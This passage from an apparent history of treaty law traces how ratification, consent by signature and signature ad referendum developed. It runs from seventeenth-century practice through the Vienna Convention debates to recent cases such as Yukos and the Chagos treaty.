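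Cases like these support one part of the argument from distance, that a ruler who cannot correct an envoy before signature needs a way to do so afterwards. In 1789 Washington gave this reason for ratification. Delay could also put a treaty's terms out of date before ratification. In March 1841, for example, Peru promised to pay American claims in instalments starting in January 1844. The Peruvian Congress moved the first payment to 1846, and the two countries exchanged ratifications only in October of that year. Jones adds that the Americans accepted the later date on condition that interest ran from January 1842, which covered part of the cost of the delay.

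But none of this gave a government the right to reject a treaty that its envoy had negotiated exactly as ordered. Bynkershoek's rules already released a ruler whose envoy had made a mistake or disobeyed orders, and a check for mistakes gives no reason to refuse a treaty if it finds none. Distance also fits the dates badly as an explanation. Messages travelled slowest in the seventeenth century, when rulers promised in writing to ratify and most lawyers thought they had to. If distance had created the freedom to refuse, that freedom should have been greatest then.

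When a matter was urgent, distance could even lead governments to act without waiting for ratification. On 15 July 1840 Britain, Austria, Prussia, Russia and Turkey agreed in London to force Mehemet Ali, the ruler of Egypt, to withdraw from most of Syria. In a secret protocol, their envoys decided to start at once, before ratification, citing the distance between their courts and the dangerous situation in Syria. Oppenheim mentions only the urgency created by Mehemet Ali's victories, but both reasons were necessary. The powers could have waited if their couriers had taken only two days, or if the crisis had allowed two months. Allied ships bombarded Beirut on 11 September, four days before the deadline for exchanging ratifications.

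Oppenheim added that representatives can waive ratification only if their governments have specially authorised them to do so, since otherwise they could escape this check on their authority by declaring it unnecessary.

### What the telegraph changed

The telegraph linked the main European capitals in the 1850s, and a lasting transatlantic cable followed in 1866. An envoy could now ask for instructions and often have them the same day or the next. Sir Horace Rumbold, a British ambassador whose career began before this change, complained in his memoirs of the "telegraphic demoralisation" of diplomats who had once had to act for themselves.

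When British commissioners negotiated with the United States in Washington in 1871, partly over the damage that British-built Confederate warships had done to American shipping, ministers in London cabled back changes to the draft. According to a well-known story, they were especially firm that it contain no split infinitives. A government that supervised its envoys this closely could not easily claim that they had misunderstood their orders.

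Ratification became quicker between European courts. The 1840 treaty allowed two months to exchange ratifications in London. In 1860, when the powers agreed to send European troops to Syria, they allowed five weeks for an exchange in Paris, according to the text in The Gazette. At Berlin in 1878 they allowed three weeks. Turkey was a party each time, so all three periods had to leave time for a journey from Constantinople. Railways and steamships probably did more than the telegraph to shorten these periods, because couriers still had to carry the signed documents.

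Lawyers almost completely gave up the old duty to ratify during these decades, even though governments could now see and approve a treaty's wording before anyone signed it. Governments therefore had less excuse for refusing to ratify. If they had claimed a free decision mainly because they could not supervise their envoys, the duty should have revived.

Legislatures, however, could delay ratification longer than the ocean crossing had. The peace between Spain and the United States after the war of 1898 is the clearest comparison with Ghent. The American commissioners in Paris received their orders by cable, including one to demand all of the Philippines, and carried them out in the treaty they signed on 10 December 1898. The Senate argued over the annexation for weeks and consented on 6 February 1899 by 57 votes to 27, one more than the two thirds it needed. The countries exchanged ratifications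 on 11 April, 122 days after signature, compared with 55 days for Ghent.

Agreements that needed no legislature's vote could take effect on signature even when the capitals were far apart. In January 1902 Britain and Japan signed an alliance in London that took effect immediately. Tokyo was farther from London than Washington was, but neither country's constitution required a parliamentary vote on an alliance, and the two governments had settled the text by telegraph.

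Two years later, on 8 April 1904, Britain and France signed several agreements in London to end their colonial quarrels. One dealt with fishing rights off Newfoundland and territory in Africa. It required ratification, and the two governments exchanged ratifications eight months later, after the French chambers had voted and the British Parliament had passed an act. Another agreement, which mattered far more to the balance of power, left Britain a free hand in Egypt and France a nearly free one in Morocco, and it took effect without ratification. The same two men signed both in London that day, so distance cannot account for the difference. The first agreement, unlike the second, transferred territory and needed parliamentary votes.

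Ratification survived in some cases where parliaments had no say. Germany and Austria-Hungary made their secret alliance of 1879 subject to ratification, and no parliament saw it. Emperor William I disliked the treaty because it was directed against his nephew, the tsar, and he ratified only after his chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, threatened to resign. Ratification was not needed here to check a distant envoy, since Bismarck had negotiated the terms himself and telegrams had reached the emperor throughout. The decision was the sovereign's, as in earlier times, and William I appears to have thought that he could still refuse.

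Slow communications, then, explain well why states came to require ratification and why they refused some treaties, especially where circumstances had changed or an envoy had disobeyed instructions. Parliaments better explain why a state could refuse a treaty that its envoy had negotiated correctly. The evidence is strongest for treaties on which a legislature had a vote, because a government could not promise what another body might reject.

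The constitutional explanation is weaker for treaties that did not need parliamentary approval, since governments acquired the same freedom over those too. Reciprocity probably helped, because a king had little reason to promise ratification to a country whose Senate remained free to refuse. Parliamentary government also encouraged the change, since a ministry that might lose its majority over a treaty wanted to keep the last decision open, whatever the constitution required. But few governments recorded why they changed their full powers or stopped protesting against refusals, so this part of the explanation rests mostly on the order of events.

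## 1919 to 2026: ratification becomes one way of consenting among several

The United States Senate refused to consent to the Treaty of Versailles in November 1919. It voted again in March 1920, with 49 in favor and 35 against, seven votes short of the required two thirds. President Woodrow Wilson had spent most of six months in Paris negotiating the treaty and had signed it himself, so neither slow messages nor a disobedient envoy could explain the refusal. France also lost a British promise of military help, because Britain had made it conditional on the ratification of a similar American promise, on which the Senate never voted.

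A government that wanted to avoid this risk could make an agreement that bound both sides on signature, as Britain and Japan had done with their alliance of 1902. Such agreements became much more common after the First World War, and lawyers began to debate whether ratification was still the normal way to consent to a treaty.

### Agreements that bind on signature

Members of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, had to register their treaties with its secretariat, which allowed lawyers to count them. Of the first thousand agreements registered, 280 were single documents that needed no ratification, and another 213 took the form of notes, which governments seldom ratified. The Swedish lawyer Hans Blix calculated that between 1932 and 1940, 47 per cent of treaties took effect without ratification.

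Ratification declined further after 1945. *First Report on the Law of Treaties* (Waldock, 1962) includes a comparison that draws on Blix's research. Sir Humphrey Waldock, a British lawyer, was then the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on treaties, the member who prepares its drafts on that subject.

| | Registered with the League of Nations | Registered with the United Nations, 1946–51 |
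|---|---|---|
| Entered into force by ratification | 50% | 25% |
| Had the title "treaty" or "convention" | 40% | 15% |
| Had the form of an "agreement" | about 30% | 45% |

Ratification became less common even among documents with the same title. Governments ratified 40 per cent of the "agreements" registered with the League, but only 15 per cent of those registered with the UN. They did not necessarily ratify fewer treaties, since they were also making many more agreements of other kinds.

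Waldock attributed the change partly to growing cooperation between governments on economic and technical matters, which produced many routine agreements. He also attributed it to governments sometimes choosing less formal agreements specifically to avoid the delay of parliamentary approval. The percentages do not distinguish between these reasons, because an agreement on postal rates and one on a military base each count once.

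Some important agreements were concluded without ratification. In September 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt gave Britain fifty old destroyers in return for leases on bases in the western Atlantic, through an exchange of notes that he did not send to the Senate. Americans call an international agreement that a president concludes without the Senate's two-thirds vote an "executive agreement". The US Congressional Research Service counted 524 treaties and 917 executive agreements between 1889 and 1939. Over the next fifty years it counted 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, so executive agreements made up about 94 per cent of the total.

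Some executive agreements take effect only after signature, so these American figures are not a count of agreements that bind on signature. Congress had also authorised many of the agreements by ordinary law, often before negotiations began, so it made its decision before signature rather than after it.

### Treaties that do not mention ratification

Most treaties specify how they take effect. Lawyers argued for four decades about what the default rule should be for the few that do not.

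The American republics adopted a Convention on Treaties at Havana in February 1928. Under it, treaties were not binding until they were ratified, even if neither the treaty nor the negotiators' full powers mentioned ratification. A state that refused to ratify was exercising a sovereign right and breaking no rule. The convention thus settled whether treaties needed ratification and whether states had a duty to ratify, two questions that older writers had often treated as one. But only a minority of the republics ratified the convention.

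The International Law Commission took up the subject in 1949, and its first rapporteur, James Brierly, left ratification out of his draft articles. The other members objected that this understated the role it still played. His successor, Hersch Lauterpacht, submitted two alternative drafts in 1953, one presuming that a treaty needed ratification and the other that it did not. He slightly preferred the first because treaties regulate important interests. If the Commission chose the second, he wanted an exception for treaties that needed parliamentary approval under the countries' constitutions.

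Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, who followed him, argued in 1956 for the opposite default, under which a treaty that did not mention ratification would not require it. If states presumed ratification, he reasoned, they would often write clauses to exclude it, but such clauses were extremely rare, while clauses requiring it were innumerable. A treaty silent on ratification also gave no date or place for exchanging ratifications. And because governments could now stay in constant touch with their negotiators, he thought it fair to assume that a government that allowed a signature without mentioning ratification did not want it.

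Fitzmaurice's evidence was weaker than he suggested. Many two-party treaties provided that they would take effect on signature or on a fixed date, and Lauterpacht counted such a clause as excluding ratification. On that view, states usually specified whether they wanted ratification or not, so a treaty's silence proved little. The evidence was much clearer for exchanges of notes. Blix found about 75 in the League's collection without a provision on entry into force, and states had ratified none of them. Of some 125 such exchanges in the UN's collection, states had ratified one.

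Waldock therefore suggested that there were two rules, one presuming that formal treaties needed ratification and the other presuming that notes and other informal treaties did not. He rejected Lauterpacht's exception for treaties that needed parliamentary approval, because whether it applied might depend on what each state claimed its own constitution required.

The International Law Commission's 1962 draft presumed that treaties required ratification. It listed four exceptions, then three cases in which ratification was necessary despite them. The scheme depended on recognising a "treaty in simplified form", which the Commission could describe but not satisfactorily define. Some governments wanted to reverse the presumption, while others complained that the exceptions cancelled each other out. By 1966 the Commission had dropped the presumption and listed the circumstances in which a state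 consents by signature and those in which it consents by ratification. It explained that treaties were rarely entirely silent on the matter, and that the choice of default would make little practical difference.

The question came up again at the 1968 Vienna conference, which met to turn the draft into a treaty. Nine Latin American states proposed a presumption that ratification was required, as did Switzerland. Czechoslovakia, Sweden and Poland proposed a presumption that signature was enough. The United Nations' *17th meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1968) records part of the debate.

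Supporters of making ratification the default mostly wanted to protect parliaments. Iran's delegate argued that making signature the default would ignore the rights that most constitutions gave the legislature. The delegate of Congo (Brazzaville) added that ratification kept the public informed of what its government had promised. Michel Virally of France, by contrast, wanted a default mainly so that states would know what followed if they failed to choose.

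Several delegates valued ratification as a chance to reconsider. Ghana's delegate said that it allowed a government to take a second look at a treaty as a whole. Greece's delegate, Krispis, said that a head of state no longer had to wait for his representative to return and discuss the treaty in person, and that the use of ratification now was to allow further consideration. If he was right, ratification was still needed even though faster communication had removed one reason for it.

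Blix, now Sweden's delegate, had spoken before any of them. He remarked that the length of the debate was in inverse proportion to the importance of the subject, and challenged supporters of a ratification default to name one treaty that had entered into force by ratification without the parties having made their intention clear. A state whose constitution required a parliamentary vote could protect itself by putting a ratification clause in the treaty. Gilberto Amado of Brazil, whose country's constitution required ratification, largely agreed with him, and called ratification "that respectable institution of the previous century".

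Other delegations preferred no default. Nigeria's delegate pointed out that neither version was likely to win the two-thirds majority it needed at the conference. Jagota of India warned that without a default, a treaty that did not say how states would consent to it would have no legal effect, which would be awkward for anyone who had relied on it. But he conceded that states would then have to specify signature or ratification, so the practical result would be the same.

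On 9 April the committee rejected a ratification default by 53 votes to 25, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it, and India and Congo (Brazzaville) abstained, although their delegates had spoken for ratification the day before. Ghana also voted against it, having said it could accept the Commission's draft. At the same meeting, Sweden and its partners withdrew their proposal for a signature default, so the conference never voted on one.

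Eight of the nine Latin American states and the Dominican Republic had also suggested that signature should bind a state when its own law classed the treaty as an administrative or executive agreement. Blix objected that this would require governments to study one another's internal law. The committee rejected the idea by 60 votes to 10.

The conference thus kept the International Law Commission's approach and added two articles, which became articles 11 and 13 of the Vienna Convention. Article 11 lists the ways a state can consent to a treaty: signature, an exchange of documents, ratification, acceptance, approval, accession, or any other means the parties agree on. Accession allows a state that did not sign to join later. Article 12 covers signature, including a provisional signature that the government later confirms. Article 13 covers exchanges of documents such as notes, and article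 14 covers ratification, acceptance and approval.

Acceptance and approval were fairly new ways of consenting to a treaty. A government that signs "subject to acceptance" or "subject to approval" can examine the treaty again without necessarily using the constitutional procedure for ratification, so parliament does not always get to decide.

Articles 12 and 14 also let a state make its own consent depend on ratification, even if signature binds everyone else. Its representative can sign "subject to ratification", or the state can specify in the representative's full powers that the signature will not be final. The Commission thought this protected each state's constitutional requirements as long as the other states had notice. The Americans had given the French the same kind of notice in their full powers of 1797.

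### What a signature still requires

Nothing in articles 11 to 14 expressly states that a government may refuse to ratify what it has signed. Waldock had proposed a paragraph leaving ratification to the state's discretion unless it had expressly undertaken to ratify, and he called this an undisputed rule. He also wanted to make clear that a promise to ratify in an envoy's full powers did not count as such an undertaking. Many governments still used such phrases in 1962, but he considered them "empty relics from the past". John Quincy Adams had based his case against Spain on this wording, which thus no longer counted as a legal promise.

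A treaty can still contain a real obligation to ratify, as some peace treaties have. Fitzmaurice argued that such a treaty binds on signature, which makes ratifying it a political act. Nineteenth-century lawyers had disagreed about whether ratification takes effect retroactively from the date of signature. Waldock considered the question settled and held that a treaty's obligations begin for a state only when it ratifies.

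The Convention recognises the freedom to refuse only indirectly, in article 18. A state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose "until it shall have made its intention clear not to become a party". The Commission had wanted this obligation to begin when states agreed to negotiate, but the conference limited it to states that had at least signed or exchanged documents. A state that has ratified has a similar obligation until the treaty enters into force, unless its entry into force is unduly delayed.

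Two international decisions from the 1920s helped establish the rule. Germany sold a state-owned factory in Upper Silesia before it had to give up the territory to Poland under the Treaty of Versailles. In 1926 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Germany could dispose of its property until the transfer. It added that only a misuse of that right would breach the treaty, and that whoever alleged misuse had to prove it. In the second case, Turkish officials seized a Greek man's property after Turkey signed the peace treaty of Lausanne but before it came into force. In 1928, in *Megalidis v. Turkey*, an arbitral tribunal held that signature alone had obliged Turkey not to impair the treaty's clauses.

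Article 18 is easy to apply when a state destroys something it has promised to hand over, but its limits in other cases are much less clear. In *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019) call it one of the Convention's most opaque provisions because it does not define what counts as a breach or what happens after one. They also doubt that it fits all treaties equally well. It seems designed for treaties between two states, although its drafters meant it to cover treaties with many parties too.

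Scholars have proposed different tests for a breach. Under one, a state commits a breach if its act would make it impossible or pointless to carry out the treaty later. Under another, which Jan Klabbers favours, it does so if its conduct shows a manifest intent to undermine the treaty. The two tests can give different results. If a country signs a human rights treaty and then jails a journalist, it can still carry out the treaty afterwards, so there is no breach under the first test, but there might be one under the second.

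"Unduly delayed" is just as hard to measure. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but cannot enter into force until forty-four named states ratify it. Several of them, including the United States, have not. Nobody can say with confidence when such a delay releases the countries that ratified long ago.

A signatory can end its obligation under article 18 by announcing that it will not ratify. President Clinton's government signed the treaty creating the International Criminal Court on 31 December 2000. On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, an under-secretary of state, wrote to the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, that the United States did not intend to join it. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, in December 1994 and did not decide to give similar notice until July 2009.

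Russia's notice came too late to avoid a claim. It had agreed to apply the Energy Charter Treaty provisionally while ratification was pending, as far as its own laws allowed. In 2014 an arbitral tribunal in The Hague held that this commitment was binding and ordered Russia to pay about 50 billion dollars to the former majority owners of the oil company Yukos. Article 18 alone would not have supported such an award. A state that agrees to provisional application gives up much of the protection that ratification offers, because it must perform the treaty before finally deciding whether to join.

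### Who makes the second decision today

Legislatures have continued to gain the right to vote on treaties since 1919. Swaine, drawing on a global survey by Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Mila Versteeg, reports that the share of countries requiring legislative approval fell when many new states gained independence after the Second World War, but that many of those states later adopted the requirement. Countries have often extended the list of subjects that need approval, and more now require more than a simple majority.

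These rules seldom protect a country after its government has bound it. Under article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state can escape a treaty on the ground that its representative lacked authority under its own law only if the breach of that law was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. The Commission had first leaned towards making a treaty's validity depend on whether the state had followed its constitution. It changed course because governments already had ample ways to make their consent subject to ratification, and because states that invoked their constitutions in this way usually wanted to escape the treaty for other reasons.

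The International Court of Justice has applied the rule strictly. Nigeria argued that a boundary declaration its head of state had signed with Cameroon in 1975 was invalid because its Supreme Military Council had not approved it. In 2002 the Court accepted that the approval requirement was of fundamental importance but held that the breach was not manifest, because other countries may presume that a head of state can speak for the country. In 2017 it upheld a memorandum between Somalia and Kenya that was to take effect on signature, although the Somali parliament had rejected it. Somalia's prime minister had not questioned the memorandum's validity in later dealings.

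Swaine concludes that treaty law strengthens governments against their legislatures. The rulings support this conclusion where an agreement binds on signature, because parliament may learn of it only after its vote can no longer prevent the obligation. They matter much less where the government has signed subject to ratification, since parliament can still persuade or compel the government not to ratify.

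In 1924, Britain began giving its Parliament a regular chance to look at signed treaties. Arthur Ponsonby, a junior foreign minister in the first Labour government, had long campaigned against secret diplomacy. He promised that ministers would lay every treaty that needed ratification before both Houses for twenty-one days, and only then ratify it. The next Conservative government dropped this practice, which became known as the Ponsonby Rule, and Labour restored it in 1929. It remained a custom without legal force until the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 replaced it.

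Ponsonby had also promised to tell the House about other agreements that might commit the country to act. The 2010 Act covers only treaties that need ratification or a similar later step, so ministers can still conclude an agreement that binds on signature without laying it before Parliament under the Act.

Governments ratify most of what they sign, though often slowly. The UN's trade and development body counted more than 3,200 investment treaties at the end of 2022, of which about 2,600 were in force, so roughly one in five was signed but not in force. The figure does not separate deliberate refusals from slow paperwork, and a government that has lost interest in a treaty rarely needs to announce it. An International Labour Organization convention on trade unions has been before the US Senate since 1949.

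A government can also want to ratify a treaty but be unable to. On 22 May 2025 Keir Starmer and the prime minister of Mauritius, Navin Ramgoolam, signed a treaty that would transfer the Chagos Archipelago, a group of British-ruled islands in the Indian Ocean, to Mauritius. Britain would lease back the largest island, Diego Garcia, for ninety-nine years because it houses an American military base. That summer the treaty completed the procedure under the 2010 Act without a successful vote against it. But ending British rule over the islands also required a new law, and the bill still had to pass both Houses.

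The American government had welcomed the treaty when Britain signed it, but in January 2026, while the House of Lords was still arguing with the Commons over the bill, President Trump called the transfer "an act of great stupidity". Ministers then postponed the next Lords debate. On the old view, Mauritius could have demanded ratification, because Starmer had signed the treaty himself and could not claim that an envoy had exceeded his orders. Under modern law Mauritius could not demand it, and article 18 at most prevented Britain from defeating the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime, for instance by giving the islands to another country.

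The bill's Conservative opponents argued that the transfer would break an earlier agreement with the United States, which provided that the islands would remain under British sovereignty. The two governments had made that agreement by an exchange of notes in London on 30 December 1966. It took effect the same day, without a vote in Parliament or Congress.

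## Signature ad referendum: a provisional signature and its confirmation

A government may want to help settle a treaty's wording before it has decided whether to sign. In that case, its representative can sign and add the Latin words *ad referendum*, which mean that the matter still has to go back to the government. The government may then confirm the signature or not.

### From taking a proposal home to signing provisionally

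The phrase *ad referendum* comes from assemblies whose members could not decide important questions themselves. For most of its history before 1848, Switzerland was a league of largely independent cantons that sent deputies to a common assembly, the Diet. Each canton told its deputies how to vote. When their instructions did not cover a proposal, the deputies took it *ad referendum*, neither accepting nor rejecting it, and brought their canton's answer to a later meeting.

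French ambassadors, who wanted soldiers and alliances from the Diet, hated this practice. According to one story, the Marquis de Puisieux cursed Switzerland as the "country of the referendum" when he left in 1708, and his successor soon complained to Paris that the Swiss could not make up their minds. The modern referendum, a popular vote, takes its name from the same practice of referring a question back.

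The Dutch States-General had a similar difficulty, because its members spoke for seven provinces and a treaty needed the consent of all of them. In January 1668 the English envoy, Sir William Temple, wanted an alliance to stop the French advance in what is now Belgium, and he feared France would use a long consultation to prevent the alliance. The Dutch leader Johan de Witt and his colleagues signed within a week without first asking the provinces. By Temple's account they were risking their lives, but the provinces approved the treaty.

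Other governments did not always wait for the Dutch provinces to decide. In November 1716, Britain and France signed an alliance that the provinces were still considering. Horatio Walpole, one of the British envoys, refused to sign because he had promised the Dutch not to do so without them, so a colleague signed instead. The Dutch joined in January 1717.

In 1668 de Witt did something close to what diplomats called agreeing *sub spe rati*, "in the hope of ratification". An envoy who agrees on these terms accepts a proposal without sufficient authority and expects approval later, whereas one who takes it *ad referendum* has not yet accepted it. *A Guide to Diplomatic Practice* (Satow, 1917), written by a retired British envoy partly for working diplomats, pairs the two phrases in a chapter on Latin and French terms.

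An envoy who openly used either phrase warned the other side that he lacked authority. This left his ruler free to refuse, even at a time when rulers generally had a duty to ratify. The Florentine ambassadors had given Pope Pius II no such warning.

Some envoys signed without authority and without saying so. In 1908 the American minister to Romania signed two conventions this way, according to the International Law Commission. He had no powers for one, and had obtained powers for the other by letting his government believe he would sign a quite different treaty. Both required ratification, and the United States ratified them. The Commission added that a state can also adopt an unauthorised signature by its conduct, for instance by relying on the treaty.

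It is harder to establish when negotiators began to write *ad referendum* beside their signatures. Satow's chapter suggests that in 1917 the phrase was still used mainly in negotiation, although his list would probably have included it in any case. Adding it to signatures was routine by July 1946, when sixty-one states signed the constitution of the World Health Organization. The delegates of Argentina, Brazil and Colombia were among the many who did so.

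### What confirmation does

In his *Report on the Law of Treaties*, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice (1956) considered a full signature to be the act of the state, but thought a signature ad referendum could be regarded as in some sense the act of the individual negotiator. At most, it implied that the negotiator personally recommended the treaty.

The modern rule is article 12(2)(b) of the Vienna Convention, which the conference took from the Commission's draft. Under it, a representative's signature ad referendum, "if confirmed by his State, constitutes a full signature of the treaty". The effect of that full signature depends on the treaty.

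Until the government confirms it, a signature ad referendum only helps to authenticate the text. An earlier version of the rule, in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 668th meeting* (1962), stated this expressly. The state is not yet a signatory, so it cannot go on to ratify. It also appears to owe less than a state that has signed subject to ratification, which must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. Waldock thought a full signature also obliged a government to consider ratification in good faith, but he did not attach that obligation to an unconfirmed signature ad referendum.

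When a government confirms a signature ad referendum, it approves the signature, not the treaty. The International Law Commission used this distinction in its 1966 commentary to separate confirmation from ratification. Confirmation therefore puts the government in the position it would have been in if its representative had given a full signature. If the treaty binds on signature, confirmation completes the state's consent. If the treaty requires ratification, the government must still ratify it and can refuse.

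The Commission's members had not always described ratification this way. Fitzmaurice had argued that, strictly speaking, a state ratifies its signature, and that people say it "ratifies the treaty" only for convenience. On that view, ratification and the confirmation of a signature ad referendum both approve a signature, and they differ in what the signature had already done. Herbert Briggs, the American member, objected in 1965 to any suggestion that a signature could be subject to ratification, arguing that a state ratifies the treaty. Waldock agreed.

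Confirmation also resembles early ratification, in which a sovereign confirmed the envoy's full powers. A government that confirms a signature today also endorses what its representative did. But it has no duty to confirm, because by writing "ad referendum" beside the signature, the representative notified the other side that the government had not yet decided.

### Why a state cannot choose the date by itself

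The government approves a signature that its representative has already given, so the signature counts from its original date. The Commission's 1962 text treated a confirmed signature as a full signature made on the original date and at the original place. Many nineteenth-century lawyers gave ratification a similar retroactive effect, but modern law does not.

Some governments asked for an exception to the backdating, and Waldock included one in his revised draft of 1965, which let a state specify a later date when it confirmed its signature. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 783rd meeting* (1965) shows that Briggs questioned the backdating itself because he saw no special advantage in it. The Commission rejected the exception the following year because it would have let a state choose between the two dates on its own, knowing what had happened in between.

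The danger is easiest to see when money is at stake. Suppose that Portugal and Morocco agree in Lisbon on 3 March to pay each other for fish that their boats catch in each other's waters. The treaty needs no ratification, and payments run from the date of signature. Portugal signs in full, Morocco signs ad referendum, and Morocco confirms on 20 May. By then it can compare the catches. If Portuguese boats have caught more in Moroccan waters than Moroccan boats have in Portuguese waters, Morocco would prefer the treaty to count from March, and if they have caught less, from May. Under the rule, the treaty counts from March in either case, unless Portugal agrees otherwise.

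The rule still leaves Morocco free not to confirm if the catches since March have been unfavorable to it. It can also wait a long time before answering. Waldock proposed in 1962 that a state should confirm within a reasonable time, but the Commission left this out of the text it adopted that June, and the Vienna Convention sets no deadline either. Portugal would be wise to insist on a deadline in the treaty.

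The backdating rule also became less certain after 1962, when the text stated it as absolute. The final article states only that a confirmed signature counts as a full one. The Commission gave the original date in its commentary, where it said that this date applied "in principle". It left exceptions to the negotiating states, which could accept a later date by not objecting to it.

It is also unclear whether a backdated signature always backdates the obligations. Fitzmaurice thought that a treaty could never enter into force retroactively unless it expressly provided for this. But when the Commission explained why a state should not choose the date, it wrote of the state being considered a "party" from the earlier or the later date, so it seems to have expected some treaties to bind from the original signature. The treaty in the fishing example settles the question by fixing when payments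 start, but a treaty that merely came into force "on signature" would leave it open to argument.

### A treaty that still needs ratification

If the fishing treaty instead requires ratification and enters into force when the two countries exchange their instruments, the dates have different effects.

| Date | What happens | Morocco's position |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Portugal signs in full and Morocco signs ad referendum | The text is fixed, but Morocco is not a signatory |
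| 20 May | Morocco confirms its signature | Morocco is a signatory, counted from 3 March, but the treaty does not bind it |
| 10 September | The two countries exchange ratifications | The treaty binds both countries from this day |

Morocco has had two chances to decline, one in May and one in September. The government might use the first to check that its negotiator accepted nothing unexpected, and the second to get a vote in parliament. Fitzmaurice described the same sequence for treaties with many parties, which might need a certain number of ratifications to enter into force. He warned that a single signature can sometimes do all of these things, so lawyers need to keep the steps separate to know what each act has achieved.

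The March date matters much less here, because Morocco's obligations start in September regardless of when it became a signatory. The date could still matter if a treaty closed for signature at the end of March. A state that signed ad referendum before then and confirmed in May would seem to have met the deadline, because its confirmed signature carries the earlier date.

Backdating can also produce an awkward result. If Morocco sold its fishing grounds to another country's fleet in April, before it was a signatory, the sale might defeat the treaty's purpose. Read literally, the rule would turn that sale into a breach in May, even though Morocco had no duty to avoid it in April. The Commission's commentary on signature does not address this case. The more sensible reading is that the duty begins with confirmation, since a state cannot be expected to obey a duty it does not yet have.

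### Initials, provisional signatures and full signatures

Negotiators may also initial a treaty, usually at the end of the talks. Initialling can look as tentative as signing ad referendum, but the next steps differ.

| Act | What it fixes | Who must act next | From when it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialling | The text | A representative must sign, unless the states agreed that initials would serve as signatures | The date of the later signature |
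| Signature ad referendum | The text, until the government confirms | The government must confirm, and then ratify if the treaty requires it | The original date of signature, once confirmed |
| Signature subject to ratification | The text, and the state's position as a signatory | The government must ratify | The state is a signatory from the day it signs, but the treaty cannot bind it before it ratifies |
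| Full signature of a treaty that needs no ratification | The text and the state's consent | Nobody, for that state | The day of signature, or a later date if the treaty provides one |

Fitzmaurice treated initials and signatures ad referendum as nearly the same thing. He considered ordinary initials automatically ad referendum, and thought a government could turn either into a full signature by formally notifying the other side. Waldock disagreed, holding that confirmation alone could never turn initials into a full signature because someone still had to sign, and that the later signature did not take effect from the date of the initials.

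Under Waldock's revised draft of 1965, a president, prime minister or foreign minister who initialled a text was presumed to have signed it. Mustafa Yasseen, an Iraqi lawyer, answered that a minister who wanted to sign would sign, and that one who merely initialled must have meant something else. Paul Reuter of France could think of only one clear exception, when a head of state signs a treaty and initials its annexes.

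Milan Bartoš, the Yugoslav lawyer chairing the meeting, raised a harder case in the International Law Commission debate. In October 1954 Italy, Yugoslavia, Britain and the United States settled the dispute over Trieste, a port that Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed, in a memorandum that their representatives only initialled. According to Bartoš, it took effect at once, although it also indicated that the governments would confirm it. Initialling thus had most of the effect of a full signature, although no minister was involved.

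The Commission finally dropped rank as a test. Under article 12(2)(a) of the Vienna Convention, initials count as a signature if it is established that the negotiating states so agreed. This rule is better than Waldock's because the other side needs to know what the initials mean and cannot learn this from an official's rank. But it works only if the states' agreement is clear enough to prove.

### Who needs a provisional signature

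Fitzmaurice thought negotiators should sign ad referendum in only three situations: when they were acting on their own initiative without specific authority, when their authority to sign had been delayed on the way, or when their government was willing to help settle the text but not to commit itself as far as a full signature would.

Negotiators therefore did not need full powers to sign ad referendum, since in two of his three situations they would not have any. When the Commission discussed the point in 1959, its members disagreed about the legal effect of such a signature and did not know enough about what governments did in practice.

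The United Nations secretariat supplied the missing information. The UN secretary-general is the depositary of many treaties, so his office keeps the originals and checks the authority of those who sign. Waldock reported in 1962 that the office asked for full powers in the same way for a signature ad referendum as for a full signature. He therefore drafted a rule requiring them for both. The Commission's final text of 1966 is more general, and applies the usual rule on full powers to anyone who authenticates a text for a state.

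This answer removed much of the original reason for signing ad referendum. A negotiator whose powers have not arrived cannot sign provisionally in the meantime if a provisional signature needs the same powers. Two of Fitzmaurice's three situations largely disappear, at least for treaties deposited with the UN. In the remaining one, a government has sent the powers but does not want to commit itself.

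Faster communication also reduced the need for signature ad referendum. By 1962 a government could telegraph its authority to its representative, who could then sign in full at once, but the signature was void if the formal document never followed. Since 1949 the UN had also accepted signing powers that a country's permanent representative in New York issued on instructions from home, if the convention required ratification. Waldock expected these practices to make both initialling and signature ad referendum unnecessary except in unusual cases.

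Waldock noted that the last days of a large conference are often rushed, so governments may not have seen the final text when the time comes to sign. Many treaties therefore stay open for signature, usually for about six months. An undecided government can read the treaty first and then sign in full or not at all, instead of signing ad referendum. The UN had never used initials to authenticate a multilateral treaty, since it could put the text in a resolution or in a conference's final record.

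This suggests that a negotiator who signs ad referendum today is usually carrying out an instruction. Waldock already thought so in 1962, believing that governments mostly ordered such signatures when they wanted to do something about a text but were not willing to give even the limited assent of a full signature. Deputies without instructions had first signed this way to avoid committing their principals, who later adopted the device to avoid committing themselves.

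Some members of the Commission doubted that signature ad referendum deserved a rule. Briggs was not sure that it and initialling were important enough for separate provisions. Shabtai Rosenne, an Israeli diplomat and lawyer, said that in his experience the choice between signing, initialling and signing ad referendum was very often political, and that its exact legal meaning was hard to determine. The Commission cut its rules on both to one short paragraph of the article on signature.

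### How signatories have used the phrase

The signatures on the World Health Organization's constitution support Rosenne's remark. States could join by signing without any reservation about approval, by signing subject to approval and accepting later, or by accepting without signing. On 22 July 1946 Britain and China signed without a reservation. Belgium signed "subject to ratification", Canada "subject to approval", and Argentina, Brazil and Colombia "ad referendum".

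These phrases all had the same result, because each of these countries became a member by depositing an instrument of acceptance, and only from the date of that acceptance. Brazil deposited its instrument in June 1948, Argentina that October, and Colombia in May 1959, almost thirteen years after its delegate had signed. None of them claimed that a confirmation had made it a full signatory since 1946.

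This is consistent with the rule that the Commission wrote twenty years later, because the constitution set out its own procedure. But it shows that the words *ad referendum* beside a name do not reliably identify the device that the Commission had in mind. In 1946 many delegates evidently used them to mean "subject to approval at home", whatever form the approval took. To tell whether a government has confirmed a signature, accepted a treaty or ratified it, a lawyer has to read the document that the government sent afterwards.

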